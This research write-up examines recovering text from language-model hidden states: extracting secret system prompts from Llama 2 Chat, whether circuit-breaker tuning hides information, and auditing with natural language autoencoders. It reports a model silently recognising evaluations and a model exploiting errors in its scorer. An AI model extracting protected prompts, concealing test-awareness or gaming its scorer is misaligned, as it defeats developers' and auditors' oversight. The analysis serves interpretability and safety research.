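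The information had reached these oracles, because a classifier reading their own hidden states at layer 33 could still identify the word far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance. Undoing the oracles' fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 also raised the probability of the right answer, more consistently than undoing it in other layers. A likely explanation is that the secret word left a trace in every state used for training but never helped the oracles answer their training questions, so they learned to ignore it.

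These results come from five words and one family of fine-tuned models. An inverter for prompts is less prone to this problem, because the prompts vary and its task is to reproduce them. But it could learn to ignore anything that safety tuning adds to every state, and training a new inverter for each model wouldn't prevent that.

### System prompts

A system prompt contains a developer's instructions to a model and comes before the user's messages. Developers often want to keep it secret, and safety tuning may teach a model not to reveal it. Nazir and colleagues tried to recover system prompts from Llama 2 Chat with the inverter they had trained on general instructions, using probabilities from 64 generation steps. They then fine-tuned part of the inverter on 50 system prompts from each collection. The token F1 scores were:

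| Test prompts | Original inverter | After fine-tuning on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 88.9 | – |
| Coding requests | 93.1 | – |
| Anthropic prompts | 65.7 | – |
| System prompts from Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| System prompts from the GPT Store | 34.1 | 43.7 |

BLEU fell even further, from 79.4 on general instructions to 7.7 and 10.8 on the two sets of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is probably because post-training discourages models from revealing system messages.

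Prompt length could explain much of the difference. Most of the inverter's training prompts come from a source that averages about 21 words, while system prompts often run to a paragraph or more. Suppose a system prompt has 100 different words and the inverter returns the first 21 correctly. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.21, so token F1 is 34.7. BLEU multiplies the score of a short reconstruction by exp(1 − 100/21), which lowers it to 2.3 out of 100. An inverter that stops too early could therefore score about as badly as this one did, even if the model's outputs contained enough information to recover the whole prompt.

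The inverter's training data also matters. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples raised token F1 by 12.4 and 9.6 points on the two prompt collections. Llama 2 Chat did not change, so at least part of the original deficit came from the inverter. Some of the gain may come from guessing common wording, since many prompts in the first collection open with "I want you to act as". Fine-tuning the inverter with a constant input instead of the probabilities would show how much of the gain is guesswork.

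To test the post-training explanation, a researcher could give Llama 2 Chat the same texts once as system prompts and once as user messages. Length and content would then be equal, so a lower score for the system prompts would have to come from how the model treats them. Inverting the same texts from the base model would help show whether post-training is the cause.

Even a clear effect might come from the reply rather than the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Nazir and colleagues warn developers not to rely on post-training alone to protect sensitive prompts.

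### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a harder case because this kind of safety tuning trains the hidden states directly. Zou and colleagues' method starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and uses two sets of texts. Let h be the original model's hidden state for a token and h′ the new model's state for the same token.

1. For harmful texts, the loss is the cosine similarity between h and h′, or zero if the similarity is negative. Training therefore pushes h′ until it is at right angles to h.
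2. For harmless texts, the loss is the distance between h and h′, so training keeps these states where they were.
3. The first loss has more weight at the start of training, and the second gradually catches up.

Zou and colleagues applied this to layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average success rate of harmful requests and attacks fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, while scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

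In two dimensions, training might move a harmful state from (3, 4) to (−8, 6), which has a cosine similarity of zero with the original. An old inverter that recognises this state by its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) would compute 5 before training and 0 afterwards. A retrained inverter could use (−0.8, 0.6) instead and compute 10. As with a rotation of all the states, the old inverter fails although the information is still available.

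However, the loss doesn't guarantee that the information survives. Rotating every harmful state by 90 degrees would reduce the loss to zero and keep the states distinct. If the harmful states left some direction of the space unused, moving them all to one point in that direction would also reduce the loss to zero, but would erase every difference between them.

Zou and colleagues also tried a loss that does favour collapse. It comes from RMU, a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, and pulls all harmful states towards the same random vector. If the loss were fully minimised, different harmful inputs would have identical hidden states, but their training with it failed to converge.

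The injectivity proof of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't cover circuit breakers, because cutting off the cosine loss at zero introduces a kink. But giving two texts the same hidden state doesn't lower this loss, so different harmful texts probably still have different states. How far apart they remain is unknown.

Zou and colleagues measured how the hidden states changed when they wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model. The cosine similarity between the original and new states changed sharply over the answer's first words from layer 10 onwards, but did not change substantially at layer 5. The new states also often had much larger norms. *Activation Oracles* describes rescaling hidden states to a consistent norm before reading them, which would correct the change in norm but not in direction. Neither the cosine similarities nor the norms show whether a retrained inverter could recover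 the text.

The change also began in the answer rather than the request, possibly because of the training data. Llama 3 refuses many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, and added refusals to the examples whose states should stay the same. An old inverter may therefore still work on the states at a harmful request, or on any state from layer 5.

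Testing both an old inverter and a retrained one on harmful answers at layer 20 would settle much of this.

### Auditing aligned models

Auditors read hidden states because a model's replies may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used for this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the target model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and another learns to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

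The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted was above 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the share was 4 percent. Researchers cannot directly check what the model recognised, but the share rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model's states towards or away from the idea of being tested.

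The descriptions also contain false statements about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the text. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than those about specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

An auditor usually has the prompt and can check the reader's descriptions against it. If the descriptions are right about harmless prompts but often wrong or vague about harmful ones of similar length, the reader is unreliable where the auditor needs it. This check matters most for a reader built for an earlier version of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw readers transfer well between fine-tuned versions but didn't study this carefully. Training like circuit breaking leaves the states of ordinary text in place, so an old reader could pass every test on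 ordinary text and still fail on harmful answers. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers the tool for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so outside researchers can try such comparisons.

A description's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it's absent. Anything that is the same in every state is part of the average state, which the second copy can learn without a description, so training doesn't reward the first copy for mentioning it. What a description mentions also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned these errors and sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about them. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way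 through mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

### Stored and shared hidden states

A refusal protects information only from people who have to ask the model for it. Someone who obtains hidden states from a server or a leaked cache can use an inverter instead.

Zhao and colleagues found names hard to recover in a test on clinical notes about fictitious patients. Their inverter got the name right in none of the summaries before preference training and in 3 percent afterwards, while the best verbalizer got it right in 9 percent. The verbalizers invented a name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, so their output could wrongly connect a real person with someone else's medical condition.

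Low recovery of names gives little assurance of privacy if the hidden states at all positions are available. Li and colleagues recovered text almost word for word from these states in the same model, despite its safety tuning. Companies that store or transmit hidden states should therefore protect them as carefully as the original text, apply the same access limits, and delete both at the same time.

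Circuit breakers are unlikely to prevent the recovery of text from hidden states. Zou and colleagues suggest using them to stop a model from producing private information, but an inverter doesn't need the model to produce anything. Medical notes and tenants' letters would also normally count as harmless text, and the training is designed to preserve the hidden states of harmless text.
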